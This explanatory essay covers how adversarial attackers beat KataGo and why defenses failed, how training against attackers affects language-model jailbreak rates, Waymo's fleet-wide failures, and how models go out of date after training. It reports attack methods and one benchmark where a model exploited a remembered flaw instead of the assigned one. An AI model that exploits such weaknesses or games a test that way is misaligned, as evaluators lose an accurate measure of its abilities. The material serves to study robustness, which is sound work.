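The attacker is a poor Go player. Wang and colleagues let the public play against it online for a month, and after more than 2,300 games it ranked at about 17 kyu, which is beginner level. One of the researchers, a novice, also beat it. These results don't fit a single scale of playing strength, because the novice could beat the attacker, the attacker could beat KataGo, and KataGo could beat any professional.

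People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a researcher on the team, learned it by studying the attacker's games. Pelrine is a strong amateur, one level below the top amateur rank according to Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick*. Playing without computer help during the games, Pelrine won 14 of 15 against a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program on a popular Go server. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Mezha, relaying a Financial Times report, quotes Pelrine as saying that the method is "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn.

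Pelrine and other players used the same method to beat several other leading programs, so the weakness was not peculiar to one network's training. An attacker could practice on a public program and then use the method against a private one.

### Three defenses

KataGo's developers had not designed it to resist such attacks, so better preparation might have stopped them. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defenses and trained new attackers against each.

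#### Training on the attack positions

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which an attacker was setting up a loop. Within about five months, the original attacker lost all 400 test games against the new network. But after Wang and colleagues trained that attacker further, it won 47% of games against the same network.

Tseng and colleagues tested later versions, which had more than twice as much of this practice. A new loop attacker beat the December 2023 network in 65% of games. The developers added positions from that attack to the training, but another attacker, using a larger and longer loop, then won 56% of games against the May 2024 network.

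A different attacker got KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, a weakness unrelated to loops. KataGo apparently predicted that it could recapture, but a rule against repeating earlier positions prevented this. KataGo had trained with that rule, and its network receives an input marking the moves the rule forbids.

#### Repeated rounds of attack and defense

Tseng and colleagues next tried to exhaust the possible attacks. They trained an attacker against KataGo, trained KataGo against that attacker, and repeated the process for nine rounds. In each round KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself.

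With a modest amount of search, the final version beat every earlier attacker in well over 90% of games. The last attacker, trained against that final version, still won 42% of games when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues also trained an attacker outside the nine rounds. It won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% at 4,096, so the training had partly protected KataGo.

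All the attackers in these rounds used loops that differed slightly in size, position and the stones inside them. A person can defend against one variation about as easily as another. KataGo learned to handle each variation it practiced, but that practice didn't reliably help it against the next one.

#### A different network

KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer combines information from neighboring points. This design could explain why it misjudged large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can compare distant parts of the board directly. It reached roughly the level of the best human players, but a new attacker using the loop strategy won 78% of games against it.

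The original attacker, which plays at beginner level and had never played the transformer, still won 2.5% of games against it. This suggests that the two kinds of network had learned a similar mistake. Tseng and colleagues think the most likely remaining cause is self-play, because an opponent that plays and evaluates positions the same way gives a program little incentive to explore unusual ones.

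The transformer also seems to have brought back an old weakness. Developers had used hand-made positions to teach KataGo a very complicated opening called the "flying dagger", but the transformer's training data didn't include those positions. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the research team's website, describes a game in which a professional played this opening and the transformer appeared to handle it badly.

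| Defense | New attacker's win rate | Positions the defended program examined per move |
|---|---|---|
| Attack positions, December 2023 network | 91% (two-stone gift) | 512 |
| Attack positions, December 2023 network | 65% (loop) | 4,096 |
| Attack positions, May 2024 network | 56% (loop) | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds, outside attacker | 81% (loop) | 512 |
| Nine rounds, outside attacker | 4% (loop) | 4,096 |
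| Nine rounds, last attacker | 42% (loop) | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% (loop) | 65,536 |

By the researchers' estimate, KataGo is already superhuman when it examines 64 positions per move.

### Progress in 2025 and 2026

A better network design may still help. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) alternated layers that combined neighboring points with layers that compared the whole board. Their network judged loops more accurately than a purely convolutional one, and their measure of how likely an attack was to succeed fell from 70% to 24%. But they measured this on 24 games from the original attacker, and a fixed attack is easier to defend against than new ones. KataGo had also learned to beat that attacker and then lost to its successors.

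KataGo switched to transformer networks in 2026. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, an announcement by a company that sells analysis of Go games, reports "fewer misreads in complicated fights". In September, KataGo's website described training with the new networks as fast and healthy. The new networks are clearly stronger on average, but that doesn't show they resist attack. KataGo's ratings are based only on games against other KataGo networks, which would not normally try to build a loop and surround it. The attackers' win rates from 2024 don't apply to the new networks either, because Tseng and colleagues tested older ones.

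A commenter on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* asked whether KataGo has one or two faults that more training could remove, or so many that a new attacker will always find another. The evidence falls between the two. Attackers have found three distinct weaknesses (early passing, loops and the two-stone gift), and a simple rule removed the early-passing weakness. Most of the later attacks were variations on the loop weakness, so KataGo may have few distinct faults. But KataGo's developers and two research teams had not removed the loop weakness after 17 months of training on it, even though they knew exactly what it was.

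### Average and worst cases

A program's average performance, like coverage, weights each situation by how often it occurs. Its worst-case performance is how it does in the situation it handles worst.

Suppose a program has 100 separate weaknesses. Each comes up by chance in one out of 100 million ordinary games, and the program always loses when one does. An opponent who knows one of the weaknesses can bring it about in 97% of games. The developers then find and repair 99 of the 100:

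| | Games lost to ordinary opponents through these weaknesses | Games lost to an opponent who knows an unrepaired weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repairs | 1 in 1 million | 97% |
| After 99 repairs | 1 in 100 million | 97% |

The repairs cut the average failure rate by 99% but don't reduce how often the informed opponent wins. Estimates of missing mass also don't account for an opponent who chooses tasks deliberately, because they assume that future tasks arrive at random.

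The repairs do make a weakness harder to find. Someone playing at random would need about a million games to find one of the 100 weaknesses, and about 100 million to find the last one after the other 99 had been repaired. This fits the results in Go, where attacks on defended programs generally took more computing for each gain in win rate than attacks on undefended ones. Wang and colleagues roughly estimated that raising their attacker's win rate against the retrained KataGo from 47% to 90% would bring its extra training to about 10,000 GPU-days, compared with about 2,200 for the whole original attack.

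But attackers don't search at random. The training program rewarded the attacker for beating weaker versions of KataGo first, which guided it toward methods that worked on stronger ones. The search also has to be done only once. After Wang and colleagues published the attacker's games, other players could use the method without repeating the search.

### People, memory and retraining

People have exploitable blind spots too. Chess players fall into opening traps, and fraudsters profit from predictable mistakes. Part of KataGo's disadvantage was that its opponents could practice against a frozen copy of it. Nobody can play a million practice games against a frozen copy of a human champion, but someone who could might find strange ways to win. Still, people do better than KataGo here, because even amateurs easily avoid the mistakes that lost it these games.

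A person who lost a huge group in the first of 15 games would also watch for the same trap in the second. KataGo's weights stay fixed between games and it keeps no record of earlier ones, so Pelrine could use the same plan every time. A person who understands the mistake needs only one idea, to count a loop's liberties once, to handle loops of any size. KataGo needed practice on each variation, which makes this one of the clearest cases where broad training failed to replace efficient learning.

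The fixed weights are only part of the problem. A language model with notes on its earlier games could in principle change its strategy without retraining, as GPT-6 Astra did when it met new rules in the ARC-AGI-3 games. But it would have to work out why it had lost, and KataGo's own estimates showed almost no sign that it was losing until the end.

Frequent retraining might be enough if it takes less computing than finding new attacks. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing. Over nine rounds, the attackers used 18 times as much computing as the defenders. They suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust, and that faster ways of finding attacks would help. Other options include training against a varied population of opponents and updating the program while an attacker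 is still learning.

Whether retraining is good enough depends on how much damage attackers can do before the next update. If they make 1,000 attempts a day and half succeed, a company that takes 30 days to retrain suffers 15,000 successful attacks, while one that takes a day suffers 500. That many lost games may be tolerable on a Go server, but 500 large thefts might bankrupt a bank.

### How far this applies to language models

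Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be one of the easier places to build a robust system. The program plays far better than people, the opponent can only place a stone or pass, and playing safely against attackers doesn't conflict with winning. A language model, by contrast, accepts almost any text, and if its developers make it too cautious, it will refuse reasonable requests.

Training against an adapting attacker does help language models resist attacks. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes a method that trains an attacking model and a defending model against each other. Three kinds of automated attack that adjusted to the model they faced succeeded in 45% to 62% of cases against the original model, and in 7% to 25% after this training. Even at a 7% success rate, an attacker with 30 different harmful requests would still expect about two to succeed.

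Developers can also limit the harm from a successful attack. *AutoDojo* (2026), a test of defenses for AI agents, found that restricting what an agent may do with information from untrusted sources worked better than trying to recognize malicious text. The rule against early passing protected KataGo similarly, because it worked even when the network misjudged the position. Companies that run language models can watch for repeated attempts and close accounts, which makes it harder for attackers to practice as freely as the researchers did against KataGo.

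Much of the work that developers want to automate rarely involves an opponent. A model that processes invoices may receive a million honest ones in a row, and during that time its average accuracy is a good guide to its usefulness. But the next invoice may come from someone who has spent a month testing which false invoices a similar model will pay, and average accuracy may not predict how the model will handle it.

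## Driverless cars and rare events on the road

The attackers in Go chose situations that KataGo handled badly, but other road users rarely try to make a driverless car fail. The hardest situations on the road mostly come up by chance, and a company can spend years preparing for them. Alphabet's Waymo has done so since it began as a Google project in 2009. Its cars do a single job and it has to report their crashes, so driving is a good test of how far a developer can get by covering one task thoroughly.

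### How Waymo builds coverage

Much of the preparation comes from driving. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The total was about 220 million three months earlier, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), so the fleet was adding roughly 4 million miles a week.

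The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* reports that by early 2026 the driving software had covered nearly 200 million miles on real roads and billions in simulation. Waymo had just introduced a simulator, the Waymo World Model, for events too rare to record. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on an enormous variety of videos. The simulator also generates the readings a car's laser sensors would produce. Examples published by Waymo (2026) include a truck facing the wrong way across the road, a tropical city covered in snow, a drive out of a raging fire, and an elephant.

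Somebody has to think of a rare situation before the software can practice it in simulation, as with practice tasks for rare kinds of office work. The software may also learn the wrong response if simulated water or smoke doesn't behave like the real thing.

Waymo also makes the task smaller. Its cars are at Level 4 on the industry's scale of automation, which means they do all the driving without a person ready to take over, but only in certain areas and conditions. Waymo chooses the areas, maps them in advance, and can keep its cars off freeways or out of bad weather. Coverage is a share of the situations a system meets, so Waymo can raise it by ruling out difficult situations as well as by learning to handle them. By November 2026 Waymo operated in 15 US cities. Paoletto (2026) writes in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo expands in stages, starting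 with trials on closed courses and moving to phased testing on public roads.

When the software can't determine what to do, the car can stop and send a question to a remote assistant, who replies with information or advice. In March 2026 Waymo employed 70 of these assistants for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

### The safety record

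Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities. The latest figures run through June 2026:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

The comparison works like this:

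1. Waymo counts the crashes it has to report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, whoever was at fault.
2. For human drivers, it uses police records of passenger vehicles on the same types of road. These exclude freeways.
3. It raises the human rate for injury crashes, because people don't report an estimated 32% of them to the police.
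4. It adjusts the human rates for the parts of each city where its own cars drive most.

Without the third step, the human rate for injury crashes would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 per million miles (3.77 × 0.68), and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower.

Serious crashes are so rare that the 95% figure is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. The low count might be partly luck, but even nine crashes would be 84% below the human figure. This category combines deaths with serious injuries, so it can't show the effect on deaths alone.

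The reduction also varies with the type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had 404. For rear-end crashes, the numbers were 88 and 169, probably because even a carefully driven car can be hit from behind.

Waymo's researchers published an earlier version of this comparison, covering 56.7 million miles, in a peer-reviewed journal (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*). The main results included 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer crashes at intersections, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund, did its own study of about 50 million miles. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction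 of 68%, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

Even the independent study depends partly on Waymo's data. Companies have to report crashes but not the miles they drive, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a sober, attentive person would compare better with Waymo than the table suggests. Crash statistics leave out problems that don't involve a collision, such as a car blocking an ambulance.

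### Waiting for a rare event

Suppose that something happens on average once in every 100 million miles. If it is equally likely in every mile, the chance of meeting it at least once in m miles is

chance = 1 - e^(-m ÷ 100 million)

Waymo estimates that 220 million miles is over 250 human lifetimes of driving, as quoted in CleanTechnica, or about 880,000 miles per lifetime. For a learner, we can take the 30 hours of practice in Steven Byrnes's proposed test and assume an average speed of 30 miles an hour.

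| Driving | Miles | Chance of meeting the event |
|---|---|---|
| A learner's 30 hours of practice | 900 | 1 in 110,000 |
| A human lifetime | 880,000 | 0.9% |
| Waymo's fleet in one week | 4 million | 4% |
| Waymo's fleet through June 2026 | 271.3 million | 93% |

If an event happens on average once every 100 million miles, a fleet has to drive about 300 million miles for a 95% chance of seeing it once, and about a billion to collect ten examples. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would need nearly five years to drive that billion. Almost no learner driver will have seen the event, and most people never will, so drivers who do meet it have to rely on what they know about roads, weather and other people.

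One such event hardly matters, but there are many kinds. If there were 1,000 kinds, each happening once in 100 million miles, a person would meet about nine in a lifetime, and Waymo's fleet would meet about 40 a week. After 271.3 million miles, the fleet would still not have seen about 66 of the kinds, and two or three times a week it would meet one that was new to it. Real events have a long tail, so the fleet would keep meeting new situations for years, even if it had fully solved every one it had already met.

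### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo had prepared for this. Its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

The trouble arose because, as an extra precaution, the cars requested confirmation from a remote assistant at some dark signals before going. A Waymo manager told city officials that the cars performed well in the early stages, The Voice of San Francisco reported, but by evening the requests had piled up and cars were waiting for answers in streets that were already jammed.

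As a rough calculation, suppose each of the 70 assistants takes 30 seconds to answer a question, so together they can answer 140 a minute. If each of 3,000 cars sends one question an hour, only 50 arrive per minute and the cars hardly wait. If 800 cars all send a question at once during a blackout, the last one waits nearly six minutes, and by then many of the others have reached another dark signal and sent another question.

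*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing with state regulators, gives the city's account and includes figures Waymo disclosed. The 829 Waymo cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. In 96% of these cases the car eventually drove on. One of the cars that didn't move delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

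The cars had dealt with dark traffic lights before. Waymo wrote that its confirmation checks had worked in smaller outages and that it had designed them for an early stage of deployment. SFMTA adds that dispatchers had already made five calls to the hotline in June 2025 without getting an effective response. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety quoted in Fortune (2025), called the episode an "operational management failure" and saw no sign that the cars' software had failed. Waymo had foreseen a single car meeting a dark light, but not hundreds of cars doing so at once. In an analysis for Stanford CIS, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to fix if the company treats each car separately.

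Waymo then changed the system so that it can alert the whole fleet to a regional outage. A manager said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that the cars no longer need to consult anyone at dark signals during such an outage. Waymo also said it had improved its staffing for large incidents. Later stoppages in San Francisco had other causes. Popa (2026) reported in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that cars ran out of charge in gridlock and blocked traffic during the Fourth of July holiday in 2026. The update for dark signals couldn't help with that, although both incidents involved many cars in the same jam.

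### Passing stopped school buses

When a US school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign from its side, and drivers have to wait. School buses are common, and Waymo's cars had been programmed to stop for them. But in autumn 2025 the cars began slowing down or stopping, then driving past while the lights were still flashing.

According to Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. It had caused no such problem until a software release on August 20 changed how the system predicted other road users' behavior. After that, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus, and move on to let the bus through.

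So an improvement to one part of the software broke something that had worked before. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions caused by the fault. It installed a correction in all 3,067 affected cars between November 5 and 17, and filed a recall in December. The recall consisted only of this software update. Waymo believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the Austin school district reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software.

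The August release may also not explain all the violations. Education Week (2026) reported that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025, and any before the release must have had another cause.

A repeat in Austin on January 12, 2026 went wrong differently. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes what happened:

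1. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus.
2. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
3. The assistant answered "No."
4. The car drove past the bus, whose stop signs were still out.

Five cars with human drivers passed the same stopped bus. The software responded correctly at first, but the person assigned to check it for mistakes then introduced an error.

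In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the correction had worked. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the correction was complete. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reported Waymo's reply that it had received no school-bus citations since March. Both statements can be true if most of the repeats happened during the winter, though police don't see every violation. The problem did return, but it may since have become rare.

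### Floods and closed freeway lanes

Another problem in 2026 involved standing water, a hazard that driving instructors know about. Waymo recalled its cars that spring because they might slow down for water on a fast road and then drive into it. According to NHTSA, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps as an interim remedy while it worked on the software.

Months before this recall, The Decoder had listed flooded streets among the scenes that Waymo's new simulator could generate. Nobody outside the company knows how much the cars had practiced with floods, but being able to simulate a hazard was evidently not enough to prepare the cars for it. Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that Waymo paused its service in the city in November after a storm flooded streets and several cars got stuck, causing traffic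 jams.

In June, Waymo issued another recall because its cars could enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed. NHTSA again recorded a limit as the interim remedy, this time on freeway driving. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered the same construction closure on Highway 101 near San Francisco, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). California barred Waymo from its freeways six days later, also citing a car that tried to get past police officers who were slowing traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every city where it offered them. This was the second halt to its freeway service in California that year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

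By the end of the month Waymo had recalled its entire fleet of 4,488 cars, both for entering closed freeway lanes and for failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Nobody had reported a collision or injury from the closed-lane problem, and Waymo was still developing a remedy, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Five months after the June recall, the only reliable protection was to keep the cars off freeways.

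### Why a whole fleet fails at once

Human drivers also enter closed lanes, but three drivers from the same company don't usually do so in a row. Suppose 100 drivers approach an unusual closure and each independently has a 1% chance of misreading it. On average one makes the mistake, and the chance that ten or more do is below one in 10 million.

Suppose 100 cars run identical software that has a 1% chance of misreading this kind of closure. The average is still one mistake per 100 cars, but 99 times out of 100 no car makes the mistake, and the other time all 100 do. A city can easily cope with one confused driver at each of a hundred closures, but 100 cars making the same mistake at one closure could shut the road.

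This exaggerates the contrast. Human errors aren't fully independent, because drivers follow each other, as some may have done past the bus in Austin. Cars with identical software approach from different angles and at different speeds, so they don't all react alike. The blackout shows another kind of dependence. The cars shared a small pool of assistants and one hotline, so each waiting car made the wait longer for the rest.

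Shared software also spreads improvements: Waymo can correct thousands of cars within two weeks, while a person who learns to recognize a flooded road changes only their own driving. But the August release spread a new fault through the fleet in the same way. Safety averages over millions of miles can therefore look excellent just before a mass failure. A city preparing for an emergency needs to know how many cars could fail together as well as how often one fails.

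### What does the adapting

One reading of this record is that coverage has produced a better driver than the average person, within limits. The low crash rate is strong evidence for this. Remote assistants in Michigan and the Philippines can't be responsible for it, because a crash at an intersection develops in a second or two, too fast for them to answer a question. The limits on where the cars drive don't explain it either, because Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on the same kinds of road in the same parts of each city. The cars may still benefit from staying off the road in storms while people keep driving.

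The other reading is that people at the company do the adapting. After every failure described here, employees or regulators decided what the cars should do. They tightened the weather limits, took cars off freeways, paused the service and sent out new instructions. A person with only 30 hours of driving practice usually works out on the spot what a lane closed with cones means. Engineers had to provide a remedy for Waymo's software, even though it had hundreds of lifetimes of driving experience.

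Each reading fits a different part of driving. Training has covered the skills that every trip uses, such as judging gaps and watching pedestrians, and the software is far better at these than the average person. It most often needs help working out what an unusual scene means. So far, this weakness has blocked streets more often than it has injured people, partly because a car that can't interpret a scene can usually stop. Stopping is a good response for one taxi, but if hundreds stop in the same city, they can delay ambulances.

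The limits also cost Waymo revenue, since it can't sell rides on roads or in weather it has ruled out. To grow, it has to keep relaxing them, which puts its cars in situations they didn't encounter in earlier driving. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that the cars kept encountering situations they weren't prepared for as the service spread to 15 cities. The safety figures in the table cover only five of those areas and exclude freeways, so Waymo will have to establish its safety record again wherever it expands.

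## Facts, software and jobs that change after training

Waymo's cars face unfamiliar situations when the company sends them to new places. A model used in the same office for years faces them too, because rules, software and even occupations change. A model's coverage is highest when its training data end and shrinks afterward, even though the model itself stays the same.

### Training cutoffs and three remedies

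A model's training cutoff is the date on which its training data end. Suppose a programming library renames the command "load" to "read" after that date. The model has seen "load" in thousands of programs, so it writes "load", and the program stops with an error, which makes the mistake easy to catch. The mistake is harder to catch if the command keeps its name but starts counting rows from one instead of zero, because the program runs and gives wrong results. There is also no error message when the model gives an outdated tax rate.

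Software changes so often that researchers sometimes have to test on fixed versions of it. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested whether AI models could attack the code inside web browsers. It fixed every component at the version from a particular date, because an update might stop a working attack.

Developers have three main ways to keep a model current:

| Remedy | What it can restore | What it can't restore |
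|---|---|---|
| Retraining on newer data | Facts and skills for which enough new examples exist | Anything after the new cutoff, or anything private |
| Looking material up at the time of use | Facts that somebody has written down | Unwritten knowledge, practiced skill, and changes the model doesn't think to check |
| Continual learning, which updates the model from its experience after release | In principle, unwritten knowledge and practiced skill | So far, most of what is particular to one user or company |

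### How quickly a model goes out of date

Suppose 1% of a company's tasks change each month and the model fails at any task that has changed. If the developer updates the model every six months with fully current data, the model fails at about 6% of tasks just before each update, and about 3% on average.

Developers now release models more often than that. OpenAI's leading public model was GPT-5.5 in May 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol in July, GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. With a new model every two months, the average would fall to 1%.

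But a new model's data are already some months old when it comes out. OpenAI released Astra on September 3 and tested it on software flaws disclosed from June onward, which it described as later than Astra's cutoff. The data must therefore have ended in June at the latest. Including this lag gives

average share out of date = monthly rate of change × (lag + interval ÷ 2)

| Interval between models | Lag | Out of date at release | Just before the next model | Average |
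|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | None | 0% | 6% | 3% |
| 6 months | 3 months | 3% | 9% | 6% |
| 2 months | None | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| 2 months | 3 months | 3% | 5% | 4% |

In the last row, releasing models twice as often would reduce the average only from 4% to 3.5%, while halving the lag would reduce it to 2.5%. Two releases can also share the same pre-training data, so the second may contain no newer information than the first. Even a 4% risk adds up over a long job. If each step in a 30-step job independently has a 4% chance of being out of date, 71% of jobs would contain at least one outdated step.

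The average also doesn't show when tasks change. Tax rules tend to change together at the start of a year, so an accounting firm might find a fifth of its tasks out of date in January and almost nothing new for the rest of the year. A model last updated in December would not help with the tasks that changed in January.

Even a model trained after a change may not have fully learned it. When a software command changes, the internet still holds thousands of programs that use the old command, and at first only a few that use the new one. Udandarao and colleagues found that image models needed exponentially more examples to make linear gains in accuracy. If language models learn software changes in a similar way, they may need to be retrained several times before they reliably prefer the new version.

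### How fast jobs change

The 1% a month was only an assumption, and the real rate depends on what counts as a change. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*, estimate that about 60% of US employment in 2018 was in job titles that did not exist in 1940. If the share of employment in older titles had fallen at a steady rate to the remaining 40% over those 78 years, the rate would have been about 1.2% a year (0.988^78 is roughly 0.4), or 0.1% a month, which is a tenth of the rate in the example.

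Job titles are a poor guide to tasks, however. A bookkeeper in 1940 wrote in ledgers and a bookkeeper in 2018 used accounting software, so most of the work changed under the same title. Employers also sometimes give old work a new title.

Tools change much faster than occupations. The flaws that OpenAI collected from June to August 2026 spanned 13 stable releases of the Chrome browser, or about one release a week. Most of those updates don't affect an office worker, but they matter a great deal to someone looking for security holes.

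New occupations therefore seem to arrive slowly enough for retraining to keep up, while tools and rules can change too fast for it. But a new occupation, unlike a new tool, starts with no records to train on and no manual to look up, because nobody has done the job before. The first people to do it have to work it out, and their work can then become training data, much as Foody predicts.

### From 100% to 39% on a security test

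The arithmetic assumes that a model fails completely at anything that has changed. Researchers can check this by testing the same skill on material from before and after the cutoff. In September 2026 the IT company noze reported an apparently dramatic example in a blog post, *GPT-6 Astra: has the AGI era really begun?* Astra had scored 100% on a test of exploiting known software flaws, but only 39% on a version built from recent ones. Noze took the drop as a sign of how much of the perfect score was due to the test rather than the model's ability.

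Both figures are correct, but the two tests differ in more than the age of the flaws. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and a footnote to its launch announcement give the details. In both tests, the goal is to make V8, the part of Chrome that runs the programs in web pages, run code the attacker chooses.

| | Original ExploitBench | June–August 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 41 | 20, all disclosed after Astra's cutoff |
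| Target | V8 on its own | V8 and official releases of Chrome |
| Scoring | Credit for each of 16 stages; full credit if any of five attempts runs the attacker's code | Whether the model runs the attacker's code by using the specified flaw |
| Highest possible score | 100% | Perhaps less, since some flaws may not allow it |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5%, or 11.5% with fewer limits on the model |

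Memory helped Astra on the original test, and OpenAI says this may have inflated its perfect score. In one task, Astra received the description of a 2023 flaw and the code that fixed it, but couldn't turn the flaw into a working attack. It then recalled a different flaw, from 2024, and exploited that one successfully. An old version of V8 still contains flaws that people found later, so a model that remembers one can exploit it instead of the assigned flaw. Most of those flaws are fixed in an up-to-date version of Chrome.

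The scoring could also account for much of the gap. Since 39% of 20 flaws is 7.8, the newer score can't be a simple count of the flaws that Astra exploited at least once. It is probably an average over repeated attempts. If every attempt had an independent 39% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeds would be

1 - 0.61^5 = 92%

The same performance might therefore have scored 92% under the original rule. But if Astra always succeeded on some flaws and never on the others, the score would still have been 39%. We can't tell from OpenAI's description where between these two figures the score would have fallen.

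A third test, ExploitGym, suggests that strict scoring matters a lot. It also uses publicly known flaws, in V8 and other software, but gives no partial credit and requires the model to use the intended flaw. Astra scored 42.4% on it, close to its result on the recent flaws.

Exposure to old flaws wasn't enough for earlier models either. In May, Lee and Brumley gave eight publicly available models the same 41 flaws with their fixes. Under the standard conditions, none got V8 to run the attacker's code, though GPT-5.5 did so on one flaw when it used OpenAI's own harness. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was not publicly available, did so on 18. Many of these flaws had been public for some time, so all nine models' training data could have included information about them.

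Comparing Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the recent flaws is a fairer way to judge it. Astra's 39.0% is more than three times Sol's better score, and during the test it discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. Astra made similar gains on other tests with unseen material. In SRE-Bench, models must work out what a program does without its source code, and all the programs come from private projects. Astra solved 88.0% on the first attempt, compared with 55.9% for Sol. OpenAI's Sandbox Bench has 22 challenges, all but one based on undisclosed flaws. Astra solved ten of them, and Sol solved one.

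So Astra's skill carried over to code it had never seen, although familiar code was probably easier. OpenAI could measure any difference by testing Astra on flaws from the months just before its training cutoff, with the same Chrome setup and scoring it used for the recent flaws.

### What looking things up can fix

Retrieval lets a model look things up. The harness searches the web or a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the model's input. The model applies these passages through in-context learning, so a tax assistant can follow a rule that took effect yesterday.

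The original ExploitBench works a little like this. It gives the model the description of the flaw and the code that fixed it, then measures what the model can do with them. Retrieval works well when the model already has the general skill and lacks only some written detail.

Search works less well when nothing prompts the model to use it. A model trained on an old tax rate may state it confidently without checking whether it has changed. A developer can require a search before every tax answer, but someone has to anticipate which answers are likely to go out of date.

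Much of what an employee learns is also never written down. Patel's examples in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* are how the parts of an organization fit together and what usually goes wrong. A model can keep notes on such things, but Patel doubts that notes can pass on a skill. He compares relying on them to teaching the saxophone by having one student try it, write down what went wrong and hand the notes to the next beginner.

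Others think a long enough input could replace most learning on the job. Employers often say new staff take six months to become useful, and a model might keep all six months in its input. Patel takes this possibility seriously but points out that it would need a lot of memory. Llama 3 70B, a model from 2024, needs about 320 kilobytes of working memory for every token in its input. In training, it stored only about 0.075 bits per token, around 35 million times less.

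Six months of full-time work is roughly 1,000 hours. At 2,000 words an hour, the words alone would take up about 640 gigabytes, compared with 140 gigabytes for the model's weights. Video uses about a million tokens an hour, so a recording of everything the employee saw would take up 320 terabytes. Newer designs store the input more compactly, and Patel doesn't think storage is the main obstacle. But people remember a few lessons from their first six months rather than keep a full record.

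### The big world hypothesis

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton think no amount of preparation will remove the need to keep learning. Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding reinforcement learning, and Javed is his former student. Javed presented their "big world hypothesis" in a March 2023 seminar, according to Amii (2023), an AI institute in Alberta. The hypothesis is that in many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent can't store the best response to every situation.

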